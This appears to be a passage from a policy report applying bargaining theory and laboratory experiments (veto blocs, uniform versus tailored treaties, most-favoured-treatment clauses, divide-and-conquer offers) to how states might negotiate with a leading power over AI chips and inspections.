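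If each acceptance is worth only 2.5, the leading power would lose money by offering 3. It instead offers each state in the veto bloc 1 and gets a deal one time in four, whereas separate talks succeed half the time. The states gain nothing either way, since a payment of 1 only covers a low cost. But when a deal fails, they also miss any benefit that the example leaves out, such as the security that inspections might bring to everyone.

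The rule of equal shares matters too. Without it, the leading power could offer 1 to one member of a two-member veto bloc and 3 to the other. If an acceptance is worth 4, it would get a deal half the time and gain 2 on average, the same as by offering 3 to both. If an acceptance were worth slightly less than 4, it would prefer the unequal offer, and the bloc's average gain would drop from 2 to 0.5. In a veto bloc of three or more, however, the leading power does better by offering everyone 3 when an acceptance is worth 4.

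### Konrad and Cusack's model

Konrad and Cusack (2013), in *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately*, analyse the same choice for intergovernmental groups such as the European Union. In their model, an outside player offers each of two states an item that is worthless to the outside player. The items could be tax concessions or, in the case of AI, permits to buy chips. Only the state itself knows how much it values its item, and that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The outside player names its prices once, and everyone knows in advance whether the states will answer separately or jointly.

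In separate talks, a state accepts a price *p* with probability 1 − *p*. The seller therefore maximises *p*(1 − *p*) for each state, which gives a price of 1/2.

In a veto bloc, or coalition with "weak ties", both states must accept. The seller maximises 2*p*(1 − *p*)², and its best price falls to 1/3.

A coalition with "strong ties" (a compensating bloc) accepts if its members' combined valuation covers the total price *P*. If valuations are independent and *P* is at most 1, the seller maximises *P*(1 − *P*²/2) by setting *P* at about 0.82, or 0.41 per item.

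The table gives the full results for independent valuations.

| | Separate talks | Veto bloc | Compensating bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per item | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a state gets its item | 50% | 44% | 67% |
| Average gain per state | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.137 |
| Seller's average gain | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Total gain (maximum 1) | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

Both kinds of bloc lower the price, which Konrad and Cusack call the strategic effect, and change how many deals succeed, which they call the efficiency effect. A veto bloc loses deals because one reluctant member can stop an eager one from buying. Its members still come out ahead because the lower price more than makes up for the lost deals. The veto bloc in the hidden-cost example lost no deals, but only because there were just two possible costs and the leading power found it worthwhile to cover the higher one. Konrad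 and Cusack's result, a lower price but fewer deals, is probably more typical.

They name three things that determine whether negotiating as a bloc benefits its members: how closely the members' preferences align, what is uncertain, and how the bloc makes decisions.

If both states always have the same valuation, negotiating as a bloc adds no uncertainty, and either kind of bloc does only as well as separate talks. In the hidden-cost example, if the states' costs were perfectly correlated, both would accept an offer of 1 or both would refuse it. The leading power would offer either kind of bloc 1 per state, and the states would gain nothing by forming one.

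Partial correlation is less harmful to blocs. In the example, the veto bloc keeps its advantage up to a correlation of 1/3, and the compensating bloc up to 0.6. Konrad and Cusack write that a compensating bloc's payoff falls as valuations become more correlated, but by their own formula it first rises slightly, from 0.137 to 0.140 per state at a correlation of 0.5.

Opposite valuations, where one state's is high exactly when the other's is low, are much worse for a compensating bloc, because the seller can predict the total and charge all of it. If there is a one-third chance of opposite valuations and they are otherwise independent, each member gains only 0.056, less than half of what it would get alone. Opposite valuations hurt a veto bloc less, because the seller still has to satisfy the more reluctant member. In the hidden-cost example, if one state's cost were always 1 and the other's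 always 3, the leading power would offer a compensating bloc 4 in total, which would only cover its costs. It would still have to offer each member of a veto bloc 3.

A state that worries about trade secrets and one that faces a difficult parliament may be a better match for a veto bloc than two states that worry about the same military secrets. Two states with the same worry probably have similar inspection costs, so pairing them adds little uncertainty. Governments often look for partners in their own position, though, and such partners may be easier to trust.

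**Uncertainty about costs.** A compensating bloc gains only from the leading power's uncertainty about its members' total cost, while a veto bloc also gains from uncertainty about which member is more reluctant. If the leading power's intelligence services learned both members' costs in the example, it would offer a compensating bloc exactly its total cost, and the bloc would gain nothing. A veto bloc would still gain when its members' costs differed, because the rule of equal shares would force the leading power to pay each of them 3. Its average gain would fall from 2 to 1, or to zero if the leading power could pay each member a different amount. Konrad and Cusack find that each member of a veto bloc should accept a price below its own valuation and refuse one above it, whether or not the members know each other's valuations.

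*Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (Bond and Eraslan, 2007) shows that a unanimity rule often makes voters better off when the proposer adapts the offer to the voting rule. Research on voting tends to criticize unanimity because it can prevent a group from using what its members know, but the paper shows that this criticism depends on treating the proposal as fixed. Konrad and Cusack's veto bloc also benefits because the proposer adapts the offer to the voting rule.

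### How much depends on the final offer

Both the example and the model assume that the outside player can make an offer and refuse to improve it. If states knew that the leading power would raise its offer to 3 whenever a state refused 1, low-cost states would refuse too. If the states could make the final demand instead, each would ask for 4 and get it, and their hidden costs would no longer matter. The case for a bloc is therefore strongest when the leading power can credibly refuse to improve its offer.

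States may also have to make offers without knowing what the leading power would accept. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) models a group that makes repeated offers to an outsider whose cost of conceding is secret. Every member favours tougher offers than it would if it were negotiating alone, because the outsider's response to a tough offer reveals more about its cost, so the members have less to disagree about later. But tough offers are more likely to fail. To limit this risk, the members gradually hand over their authority until one of them controls the negotiation. A bloc that doesn't know how many chips Washington would release might therefore ask for too much at first and end up following its most influential member.

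Konrad and Cusack also assume that members keep their promise to act together, but a member that likes its own offer is tempted to accept it even if its partner refuses. They cite early research finding that wartime allies kept only about a quarter of their commitments, and later work putting the figure at about three-quarters.

When states join also matters. In the hidden-cost example, only low-cost states gain from a veto bloc, because a payment of 3 just covers a high cost. A state that rushed to join after learning its cost would therefore reveal that its cost was low. Konrad and Cusack note that forming a coalition reveals nothing if the members do so before they know their own positions. For AI inspections, this would mean agreeing on the bloc before anyone has drafted detailed inspection rules.

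### Lying to other members

The compensating bloc works only if its members report their costs honestly, and Konrad and Cusack assume they do. Suppose the leading power has offered two states 4 in total, and the bloc promises to cover each member's stated cost and split the rest equally. If both states have a low cost of 1 and say so, each gains 1. If one of them claims a high cost of 3 instead, it gains 2 and its partner gains nothing. A low-cost state also loses nothing by lying when its partner has a high cost, because it would have gained nothing from that deal anyway. But if both low-cost states lie, the bloc turns down an offer worth twice their true costs.

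The bloc could make honesty worthwhile if the offer it had to distribute rose to about 4.67. Two low-cost states would then get 2.33 each, while a low-cost state with a high-cost partner would get 1.67 and its partner 3. A low-cost state would gain 1 on average whether it lied or not, so it would have no reason to lie.

If an acceptance is worth 4, this is also the leading power's best offer. It gains 2.5 on average instead of 3, and the bloc gains 1 instead of 0.5. Distrust between the members forces the leading power to offer more, much as the veto did. But if an acceptance is worth less than 3, the leading power prefers to offer 2 and get a deal only one time in four. If the members had trusted each other, an acceptance worth between 2.5 and 3 would have led to a deal three times in four.

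Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, finds a similar temptation between states deciding how closely to cooperate. Close cooperation can be hard to reverse, and some states would suffer more than others if it ended. Suppose it is worth 2 in total, and that one state would lose 1 and the other 4 if it collapsed. Once both have committed, the less vulnerable state can demand new terms. Under the Nash solution, it then gets 2.5 and the vulnerable state gets −0.5. A side payment of slightly more than 0.5 would solve the problem if everyone knew which state was which.

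If vulnerability is secret, a less vulnerable state always has a reason to claim that it is vulnerable. That claim lets it avoid making a side payment if its partner is vulnerable, and receive one if its partner is not. Urpelainen shows that states that differ in vulnerability therefore cannot cooperate closely while honestly revealing how vulnerable they are, even when the joint benefits are very large. They have to settle for shallower cooperation, in which the more vulnerable state may even have to pay the other to be honest.

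The model has two states and no outside power, but the same problem could arise inside an AI bloc. If members moved their public services to a shared data centre, those without good alternatives would want compensation for the risk of being trapped, so every member would have a reason to claim it had no good alternatives. Urpelainen suggests costly signals as a remedy, but they work only if vulnerable states can send them with less sacrifice than others, which may be rare. Putting an international organisation in charge of the shared project could prevent later demands for new terms, though it would help less if governments still had to carry out the policies themselves.

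### Very large blocs

Members of a large bloc are more tempted to lie about their private costs, because a single member's claim is unlikely to decide whether the deal goes through. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. If each party's gain or loss is private and unrelated to the others', the probability of agreeing on a worthwhile change approaches zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the change would be worthwhile.

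In the hidden-cost example, suppose each acceptance is worth 2.5 and the bloc is very large. The average cost is almost certainly close to 2, so everybody knows that a deal is worthwhile. But each member can claim a cost of 3 with almost no risk of preventing the deal. There is not enough money to pay everyone 3, so no deal is made. In a veto bloc with equal payments, the leading power would offer each member 1, and the deal would succeed only if every member had a low cost. The probability of this is 1/4 with two members, 1/32 with five and less than one in a thousand with ten.

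If each acceptance is instead worth 4 to the leading power, it can afford to pay everyone 3, so a veto bloc of any size gets a deal and gains 1 per member on average. Mailath and Postlewaite's result is therefore a warning about agreements only moderately valuable to the leading power, rather than about large blocs in general.

Size can also weaken a compensating bloc, even if its members are honest. In a large bloc, high and low costs tend to balance out, so the leading power can predict the total and offer little more than 2 per member. This matters little for a realistic bloc of states, because the effect requires a very large number of members. When an acceptance is worth 4, each member gains 0.25 on average in a bloc of two, about 0.41 in a bloc of ten and about 0.2 in a bloc of a hundred.

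Mailath and Postlewaite assume that the parties' positions are independent of one another. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, extend the result to groups whose members may know a lot about their neighbours but little about everyone else. Members exaggerate their losses from a change or play down their gains, so in a large group either nothing changes or some members are forced to accept a loss. Lehrer and Neeman study procedures that treat all members alike, so a bloc that could use detailed knowledge of particular members might do better.

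Lehrer and Neeman illustrate the problem with American oil fields, where owners of neighbouring wells can gain by managing a field as a single unit. The industry generally agreed that this was efficient. Yet in 1975, more than a century after oil was first discovered in the country, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully under joint management.

Having many participants is harmless, and even helpful, if none of them has a veto. Gresik and Satterthwaite, in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, find that the losses from private information shrink as more traders join a well-designed market. Each trader can then deal with someone else if one partner demands too much. This could apply to a market for computing power, but not to a treaty that every party must sign.

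### Hiding a willingness to compromise

Members of a bloc may also disagree about what to ask for. One might want guaranteed access to models while another cares more about chips. Each would probably accept the other's plan rather than get nothing, but has a reason to hide this.

*Brook no compromise* (Yao 2024) models two allies who prefer different reforms and must agree on one to replace a status quo that both dislike. A "soft" ally would accept the other's reform if necessary, and a "hard" one would not. Each occasionally gets a chance to permanently rule out the other's reform. Hard allies do this at the first opportunity. Soft allies may wait, because the longer the other side fails to act, the more likely it is to be soft too. A soft ally that waits too long risks having to accept the other's plan, but if it acts too early against a hard ally, both are left with the status quo, even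 though the soft ally would have accepted the other's reform.

With one set of values that Yao uses, a soft ally who never waits ruins the negotiation 25% of the time when the other ally is hard. If it waits as long as a hard ally takes on average to reveal itself, this falls to about 9%. Leaks also help, because a soft ally whose position has become public can learn less from the other's silence, so it waits longer and makes fewer mistakes. Even the prospect of a leak has a similar effect.

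In this model, the only downside of waiting is the risk that the other ally acts first. In AI negotiations, a bloc that spent a year working out its members' real positions might also find that the models and chips it was asking for were out of date. Such a bloc might do better to settle its priorities before talks begin.

The bloc could also stop requiring unanimity. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) point out that negotiators may pretend to oppose an agreement to win concessions, and that requiring less than unanimity may discourage this. But a bloc that can overrule its most reluctant member loses some of the pressure that raised the leading power's offer from 1 to 3.

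## How a leading power chooses between one treaty and many deals

A leading power helps decide whether non-leading states negotiate jointly or separately. If it wants inspections or compute limits in many countries, it can write one treaty for all of them, make a separate deal with each, or combine the two. Its choice depends mainly on what it would have to give up under each option, and determines how much the other states gain.

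### The price of uniform terms

Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* models a "founder" that pays other states to cut back an activity that harms everyone. The founder makes each state a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it offers one treaty with uniform terms, it has to pay every member enough to satisfy the one with the highest compliance cost, so the others receive more than they need. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the member surplus. Separate deals avoid it, because the founder can pay each state exactly its compliance cost. But the founder then has to negotiate, monitor and enforce many agreements instead of one, which multiplies its transaction costs.

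Suppose a leading power wants five states to accept inspections. Their compliance costs are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, and everybody knows them. Each agreement costs the leading power 2 to negotiate and run, however many states sign it.

| Arrangement | Payments | Cost of agreements | Total cost | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text for all five | 45 | 2 | 47 | First two states 8 each, next two 7 each |
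| Five separate deals | 15 | 10 | 25 | Nobody |
| One text for four, separate deal for the fifth | 17 | 4 | 21 | First two states 1 each |
| One text for four, fifth left out | 8 | 2 | 10 | First two states 1 each |

A single text for all five states must pay each of them 9, so 30 of the 47 total is member surplus. The cheapest way to include every state is a common text for the first four and a separate deal with the fifth. The first four states' costs are so close that overpaying two of them by 1 is cheaper than writing more agreements. The fifth state's cost is so much higher that a separate deal is worth the extra 2.

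Including the fifth state adds 11 to the total, so the leading power includes it only if its participation is worth more than 11. A single text for all five would include everyone at the lowest total only if each agreement added more than 28.

Thompson and Verdier assume that most states have moderate compliance costs and a few have very high ones. The founder may then offer a common text to the low-cost states, separate deals to some costlier ones and nothing to the costliest. They predict uniform terms when transaction costs are high and the member surplus is low, and separate deals when transaction costs are low and the member surplus is high. When both are high, they predict a mixture of the two and more exclusion than in any other case. Members will probably commit to little under the common text, because the founder can obtain demanding commitments more cheaply through separate deals.

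Climate policy combines a common treaty with terms that differ by country. The Kyoto Protocol set different emission targets for different industrialised countries, and Japan, Canada and Russia ratified it after the European Union let them count more of the carbon absorbed by sinks such as forests. Even so, only 38 countries accepted binding targets. Nuclear non-proliferation, which Verdier studied in 2008, combines a common treaty with separate American security guarantees. By contrast, human rights treaties set the same terms for all members, and foreign investment depends mostly on bilateral treaties.

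These cases illustrate the model but are a weak test of it, because Thompson and Verdier judged for themselves whether transaction costs and the member surplus were high in each of the four areas they compared. World trade fits only partly, since the model predicts high exclusion but more than three-quarters of states had joined the trade regime by the mid-1990s.

### What a bloc could change

The model also assumes that the smaller states cannot coordinate their response. If they could, they might insist on uniform terms for all five or no agreement. Suppose each state's participation is worth 12 to the leading power. It would gain 39 from the mixed arrangement, but it would still gain 13 by paying a total of 47 for uniform terms. If it believed the threat, it would give in, and the states' total gain would rise from 2 to 30. If each state's participation were worth only 9, the leading power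 would refuse to pay 47 for something worth 45, and the two states willing to join for the least would lose the small gain they could have had.

The fifth state is this bloc's weak point, because its high cost raises everyone else's payment while a payment of 9 leaves it with no gain. The leading power could offer it slightly more than 9 to leave the bloc, and then offer the others 2 each. This is a divide-and-conquer offer, though it looks the same as the mixed arrangement in the table.

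The bloc would also need a penalty for leaving. Even if the members shared the surplus equally, the leading power could cut its costs from 47 to about 27 by buying off the fifth state and signing a common text with the other four.

### When states hide their costs

If the leading power does not know each state's cost, every state has a reason to claim a cost of 9. Five separate deals would then cost 55, compared with 47 for one text, so tailoring the terms would save nothing. Thompson and Verdier conclude that private information favours uniform terms. The leading power can publish one offer and let states decide whether to sign, without finding out anyone's exact cost.

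This hurts states with unusually high costs. To attract the fifth state, the leading power would have to raise the common payment from 2 to 9, paying the other four 28 more in total and the fifth 9. It would do so only if the fifth state's participation was worth more than 37, compared with 11 when costs were known. A state that really has military files in its data centres may therefore need to prove it to be included.

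### Why tailored terms cause delay

States can also try to prove their reluctance by holding out. *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation* (Harstad 2007) models two regions whose policies affect each other, where neither knows how much the other values an agreement. Tailored terms and side payments can fit the agreement better to local conditions, but they also give the regions more to fight over, which causes delay.

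In an early version of the model, from Harstad's *Organizing Cooperation* (2003), two regions divide the work of cleaning up pollution. Each region is either eager or reluctant, and neither knows which the other is. If they did know, an eager region with a reluctant partner would do most of the work, because it has more to lose from waiting. An eager region is therefore tempted to act reluctant, and a reluctant region can prove that it is reluctant only by waiting longer than an eager one would be willing to. If both regions must do equal amounts of work, neither gains by seeming reluctant, and they agree at once.

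For example, suppose the whole clean-up costs 1, and cleaner air is worth 1.6 to an eager region and 1.2 to a reluctant one, with both types equally likely. If 30% of each region's pollution crosses the border, Harstad's formulas give the two regions an average total gain of 0.40 under uniform terms and 0.34 under tailored ones. With tailored terms, delay wipes out 28% of the gain when one region is reluctant and 56% when both are.

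If only 20% of the pollution crosses the border, an eager region benefits more from cleaning up at home and has less reason to pretend to be reluctant. In this case, delay reduces the gain by only about 6% when one region is reluctant and 13% when both are, and tailored terms give a higher average gain than uniform terms (0.44 versus 0.40).

In general, Harstad finds that uniform terms are at least as good as tailored ones, without side payments, when

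*h* × [2(*v* − 1)(1 − 2*e*)/*e* − 1] ≤ 3.

Here *e* is the share of pollution that crosses the border, *v* is the average value of clean air, and *h* is an eager region's gain from a uniform agreement divided by a reluctant region's gain. The left side is 0.2 in the first example and 4.2 in the second. Uniform terms are therefore more likely to be best when most of the benefit goes to others, the regions are similar, and the agreement is not very valuable. The regions' patience makes no difference, because the less patient they are, the shorter the wait needed to prove reluctance.

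A ban on developing uncontrollable AI would protect other countries about as much as the one adopting it, which is a reason to set the same terms for every country. The case for tailoring terms to each country is stronger for rules that mainly protect the local power grid from large data centres.

Harstad's result depends on three conditions that an AI treaty might not meet. Both regions must gain from a uniform agreement, which rules out a case like the fifth state in the inspection example. They must commit to uniformity before they know their own positions, or a reluctant region will ask for special terms. The two regions must also bargain as equals, without a leading power that can make a final offer.

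### Side payments and tougher negotiators

If the regions can pay each other, Harstad finds that tailored terms are always at least as good as uniform ones. A region can then reveal its position through what it proposes. For instance, when most pollution stays in the region that produces it, an eager region would not want to pay its neighbour to clean up, so a region that offers to pay is probably reluctant.

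But banning both tailoring and side payments can be better still. This is most likely when the regions are similar, there is little room to divide the work unequally, and each region's work benefits both about equally. If the terms must be uniform, side payments only give the regions something else to haggle over.

Side payments can also affect whom governments send to the talks. In *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024), each state wants a negotiator who values the project less than its voters do, because other states will pay more to win over a reluctant negotiator. Suppose a project is worth 2 per state on average, and later events could raise or lower that value by up to 2 for every state, so the project is always worthwhile. With five states, each would choose a negotiator who values the project 3.2 less than its voters do, and the negotiators would approve it only 20%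 of the time. With ten states, they would approve it 10% of the time.

Without side payments, states have no reason to choose such negotiators. If all states gained equally, they would always approve the project, but a single state that expected to lose could block it. Side payments are therefore most useful in small groups whose members differ a lot.

This complicates the earlier advice to hold a bloc together with side payments. The members could reduce the problem by fixing a formula for the payments before they appoint negotiators, so that a tough negotiator could not win a larger share. They would also have to believe that the payments would arrive. Princeton SPIA's *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results* reports Kapstein's finding that states are more likely to keep to the terms of a side payment when its political and economic costs are low.

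### Secret deals that undermine earlier ones

Separate deals are easier to keep secret than a treaty, and Thompson and Verdier note that such deals let a founder avoid publicly justifying each side payment. But this secrecy can hurt both sides, a problem the economists Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole wrote about in 1990 in research on suppliers that sell to competing companies.

Imagine two neighbouring states that compete to host AI companies. Each can buy a small or a large allotment of chips, and the value of its chips depends on what the other buys.

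| | Neighbour has a small allotment | Neighbour has a large allotment |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a small allotment | 6 | 2 |
| Value of a large allotment | 9 | 4 |

If the leading power can charge each state the full value of its chips, it does best by selling two small allotments for 6 each. But once the first state has paid, the leading power can earn more by selling the second a large allotment for 9. The first state's chips, for which it paid 6, are then worth only 2. If offers are secret, each state will expect the other to be sold a large allotment. Each will buy a large allotment but pay no more than 4 for it, so the leading power earns 8 instead of 12. If the leading power and each state split the gains equally, secret offers would leave the states worse off too, with each gaining 2 instead of 3.

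*Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting* (McAfee and Schwartz, 1994) shows that the obvious remedy, a clause entitling each buyer to the terms other buyers get, generally fails even when the buyers are alike. In the example, the clause would let the first state pay another 3 to exchange its small allotment for a large one. The state would not do so, because the exchange would raise the value of its chips only by 2, from 2 to 4.

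McAfee and Schwartz suggest that suppliers make cruder commitments instead, such as selling exclusively to one buyer or giving every buyer the same contract and rarely changing it. A leading power could similarly publish a binding limit on the chips it will sell in a region.

The problem arises only when one state's deal makes another's less valuable. It could affect military rivals, competing data-centre hosts, or states that have paid for priority on the same crowded servers. Two distant countries that use the same model in their hospitals have much less to worry about. Bagwell and Staiger study a similar risk in trade, where governments negotiate with different partners at different times and later deals can change the value of earlier concessions.

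### Most-favoured-treatment clauses

A most-favoured-treatment clause gives an early signatory any better terms that a later one receives. This kind of clause fails in the chip example, but it is better suited to the problem that states may delay signing in the hope of a better offer.

*The Use of Most-Favored-Nation Clauses in Settlement of Litigation* (Spier, 2003) studies a defendant facing many plaintiffs. The defendant knows the general distribution of their claims but not how strong each one is. It would like to settle early, but after the first settlements it is tempted to offer the remaining plaintiffs more to avoid a trial, so some plaintiffs wait. Under a most-favored-nation clause, the defendant would have to pay any increase to the early settlers as well, so it does not raise its offer and nobody gains by waiting.

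The clause can also make the offer worse. In one of Spier's examples, claims average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, a trial costs the two sides 40 in total, and delay costs them 10. Without the clause, 49% of plaintiffs settle early, 42% settle late and the rest go to trial. With it, the early offer is 5 lower, 83% settle early and the rest go to trial. The savings from avoiding delay slightly outweigh the cost of the additional trials, but if the standard deviation is 5, the additional trials cost more than avoiding delay saves.

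Whether plaintiffs gain or lose depends on the claims just above the strength at which plaintiffs stop settling. The clause lowers the offer if these claims are rarer than claims at the cutoff, and raises it if they are more common. Very high compliance costs are probably rare among states, so the clause could well lead a leading power to offer less.

It could also exclude the states that are hardest to satisfy. In the inspection example with known costs, a separate deal for the fifth state added 11 to the leading power's costs. If the other four had most-favoured-treatment clauses, each could claim another 7, raising the cost of adding the fifth state to 39. A leading power that valued the fifth state's participation at 20 would then leave it out, and the other four would still get only 2 each.

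The drafting of such a clause also matters. In 2000, four of the five large record companies suing the website MP3.com for copyright infringement settled for a reported $20 million each, and their settlements included a clause of this kind. The fifth, Universal, held out and got $50 million. The parties negotiated that sum in the judge's chambers, but it was formally a court judgment, so the other four could not claim the same amount. A leading power might similarly avoid the clause by describing extra chips for one state as military aid or a research partnership.

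A state that signs early may still want the clause for its own benefit. *Exploiting Future Settlements* shows that an early plaintiff can use such a clause to profit from the defendant's later negotiations with someone else. The prospect of an extra payment also makes the early plaintiff more willing to reveal how strong its case is, so fewer cases go to trial.

*Multi-lateral trade negotiations and the Most Favored Nation clause* (McCalman, 2002) finds that the most-favored-nation clause can make trade negotiations more efficient than a set of bilateral talks when countries have private information, especially if many countries take part. Uncertainty about any one partner matters less when the terms apply to all of them. But *The Rise and Fall of the Most-Favored-Nation Clause* (Cebi and Ludema, 2002) describes earlier work by McCalman, which found that the large country is always worse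 off with the clause because it can extract less from the small ones. Non-leading states should therefore expect to give something in return for it.

Cebi and Ludema also compare conditional and unconditional clauses. A conditional clause extends a benefit only to partners that make concessions in return, while an unconditional clause extends it to all partners. Under an unconditional clause, large countries can't threaten to withhold access, so they have to offer more to get small countries to sign. But in the model, secure access also draws workers and capital in small countries into export industries, which makes those countries more willing to open their own markets. As exports grow, large countries lose more from free riding and may turn against the unconditional clause.

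Ludema (1991) is more optimistic in *International Trade Bargaining And The Most-Favored-Nation Clause*, and finds no free riding when all countries bargain together under the clause. Cebi and Ludema say this result depends on no country having to carry out an agreement unless every country supports it.

An unconditional clause for AI might guarantee access to American models even for states that refused inspections. More hospitals and ministries would then risk building on those models, which could make their governments more willing to cooperate later. But the United States would give up one of its main ways of persuading those governments to accept inspections.

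### Sharing information about offers

A government can't enforce a most-favoured-treatment clause if it doesn't know what others received. States that share their offers can catch violations, and may also prevent the losses in the chip example. If neither state paid until it had seen the other's final contract, the leading power could no longer sell one a small allotment for 6 and then secretly sell the other a large one. It could instead sell each state a small allotment at a good price, and all three could gain. *Vertical relations, opportunism, and welfare* similarly finds that, in standard models of price competition, everyone does better when retailers can exchange cost-related information.

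Past offers also help countries estimate how much a leading power is willing to offer. If Washington gave one country 30,000 chips in return for inspections, a similar country has good reason to doubt that 10,000 is the most it can get. But the first country may have received more because its data centres were more important to inspect.

One risk of openness is that it can help divide-and-conquer offers succeed, as Miklós-Thal and Shaffer found. A leading power that expects governments to compare terms also has a reason to refuse exceptions, since the next state could demand the same exception. States with unusually high costs are again the most likely to lose from this.

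Members of a bloc may also misreport the offers they receive, for example to hide a private concession. They could share the actual documents instead of summaries, but a leading power can make confidentiality a condition of its offer. The members would therefore have to agree before the talks to reject any confidentiality terms that would stop them from showing each other their offers.

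## What laboratory experiments show about group bargaining

In a laboratory, researchers can pay people according to the payoffs in a bargaining model, change one rule, and see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

### Whether size wins better terms

In theory, a bloc helps its members when the other side can substitute one member for another. For buyers, this means a large buyer should get a discount only if each extra unit costs the seller more than the last. Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2007) tested this on 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?* In each of 60 rounds, a seller faced two small buyers who wanted one unit each and a large buyer who wanted two. A unit was worth 100 points to any buyer. The buyers bid without seeing each other's prices, and the seller accepted or refused each bid.

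Four units always cost the seller 80 in total, but the researchers varied how that cost was divided among the units. In the rising-cost version, the units cost 0, 5, 15 and 60. A small buyer is in the position of the last customer, whose unit costs 60, and should have to pay that much. The large buyer's two units cost 15 and 60, an average of 37.5. The table shows the results from the last 30 rounds.

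| Cost of each extra unit | Predicted bid per unit (large, small) | Average bid (large, small) | Bids refused (large, small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 37.5, 60 | 39.5, 44.8 | 10%, 40% |
| Constant | 20, 20 | 34.6, 34.5 | 17%, 10% |
| Falling | No single prediction | 40.9, 40.2 | 2%, 4% |

The large buyer's discount appeared only with rising costs, as predicted, but it was about 5 points instead of 22.5. Small buyers bid too little, and sellers often refused them. If refusals count as zero, the large buyer earned about 53 points for each unit it wanted and a small buyer about 31. That gap is very close to the predicted one, but most of it came from fewer refusals rather than a lower price. For states competing for scarce chips, the main benefit of buying as a group might also be a better chance of getting any.

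The falling-cost version corresponds to complements, for which the simple theory recommends separate talks. It tests that advice only weakly, because this game allows the large buyer to pay more, less or the same. The large buyer was also a single person with no partners to persuade.

Another experiment, *When Do Large Buyers Pay Less?*, tests a different theory, in which discounts depend on a buyer's relative size and on how many sellers compete. The results also closely matched the predicted pattern. A bloc may therefore gain more from its size when American and Chinese suppliers compete for its business.

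### Buying off members

The experiments on exclusive contracts are closer to the problem of holding a bloc together. In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) had 198 students in Copenhagen play a game with one seller and two buyers. If both buyers refused the seller's offers, a cheaper rival entered the market and each buyer earned 500 points. If either accepted, the rival stayed out and each buyer earned 165, plus any payment it accepted. The seller earned 500 minus those payments if it kept the rival out, and 50 if it did not.

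A buyer therefore loses 335 when the rival stays out, so a payment just above that is certain to win one buyer over. Since keeping the rival out is worth 450 to the seller, a divide-and-conquer offer should always succeed. If the seller approaches the buyers in turn, the offer should cost almost nothing, because the first buyer knows that the seller can still win over the second and has no reason to hold out for more than a token payment.

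| How the seller made its offers | Predicted success | Actual success | Average payments when successful | Buyers' combined earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both at once | 0–100% | 53% | 286 | 791 |
| Different offers at once | 100% | 59% | 254 | 755 |
| In turn, first offer public | 100% | 81% | 248 | 658 |
| In turn, first offer secret | 100% | 74% | 261 | 693 |

Being able to make unequal offers by itself barely helped the seller, and the difference between 53% and 59% is not statistically significant. Approaching the buyers in turn helped much more, but sellers still gave up a substantial number of points to first buyers, who almost never accepted less than 35 and were offered more than 180 on average.

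The strategy that theory recommends also did badly when sellers made both offers at once. In about 27% of pairs, the seller followed it, offering one buyer enough to guarantee acceptance and the other little or nothing. These pairs earned the seller 119 on average, compared with 183 for all others. Sellers earned more by making both buyers a moderate offer and relying on the buyers' distrust of each other.

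This suggests that states should answer a leading power at the same time, even if they receive its offers on different days. The evidence on secrecy is less clear. In the main experiment, hiding the first offer from the second buyer made no significant difference. But in other sessions, where students had already played the version with equal offers, approaching buyers one after another worked better only if the first offer was secret. Boone and colleagues suggest that buyers who had done well earlier may have come to expect more.

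Landeo and Spier had earlier tested what happens if buyers can talk to each other before they decide. When the seller had to make equal offers, talking made the buyers more likely to refuse together and led the seller to offer more, even though nothing they said was binding and in theory it should have made no difference. Without communication, the buyers often failed to refuse together, although both would have been better off if they had.

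Communication gave less protection when the seller could make unequal offers. The seller then used divide-and-conquer offers more often and succeeded more often than with equal ones. States that consult each other would therefore still benefit from the earlier suggested rule that any offer to one must go to all. Landeo and Spier's working paper also found that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude the rival profitably. This fits the theoretical result that divide-and-conquer offers can fail when targets cannot see what others received.

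*Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo, 2015) reports that buyers also accepted contracts more readily from a human seller than from a computer programmed to follow the same pattern of offers. The payoffs were identical, so the models don't explain the difference. Landeo suggests that buyers felt they should return a favour when a person made what looked like a fair offer. In a follow-up experiment, Landeo and Spier added a fourth player as the excluded rival. When the rival could message the buyers, the seller succeeded less often and had to make better offers. A company building a shared AI model could play the rival's part in a bloc by reminding members what they would lose.

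Landeo also describes an experiment by Angela Smith that varied the number of buyers and the share of them the seller had to sign up. Requiring a larger share made the seller significantly less likely to succeed, while the number of buyers had no significant effect. This supports the earlier advice to design a bloc that can survive some defections. Adding members would not help if losing one could still make the bloc collapse.

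### When only one side knows what is at stake

In all these games, everyone knew the payoffs. Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher studied the effect of secrecy in a 1991 experiment on strikes, in which two players bargained over a sum of money and only one of them knew how large it was. The informed player had a reason to understate it.

Their theory predicts strikes when the large sum, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the small one, because the uninformed player then does better on average by demanding more than the small sum can cover. Similarly, the leading power in the earlier inspection example sometimes did better with a low offer.

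Strikes were more common in the games where the theory predicted them, so the hidden information affected behaviour roughly as expected. But some pairs failed to agree even in games where the theory predicted no strikes. In AI talks, a generous offer would therefore reduce the risk of breakdown without removing it.

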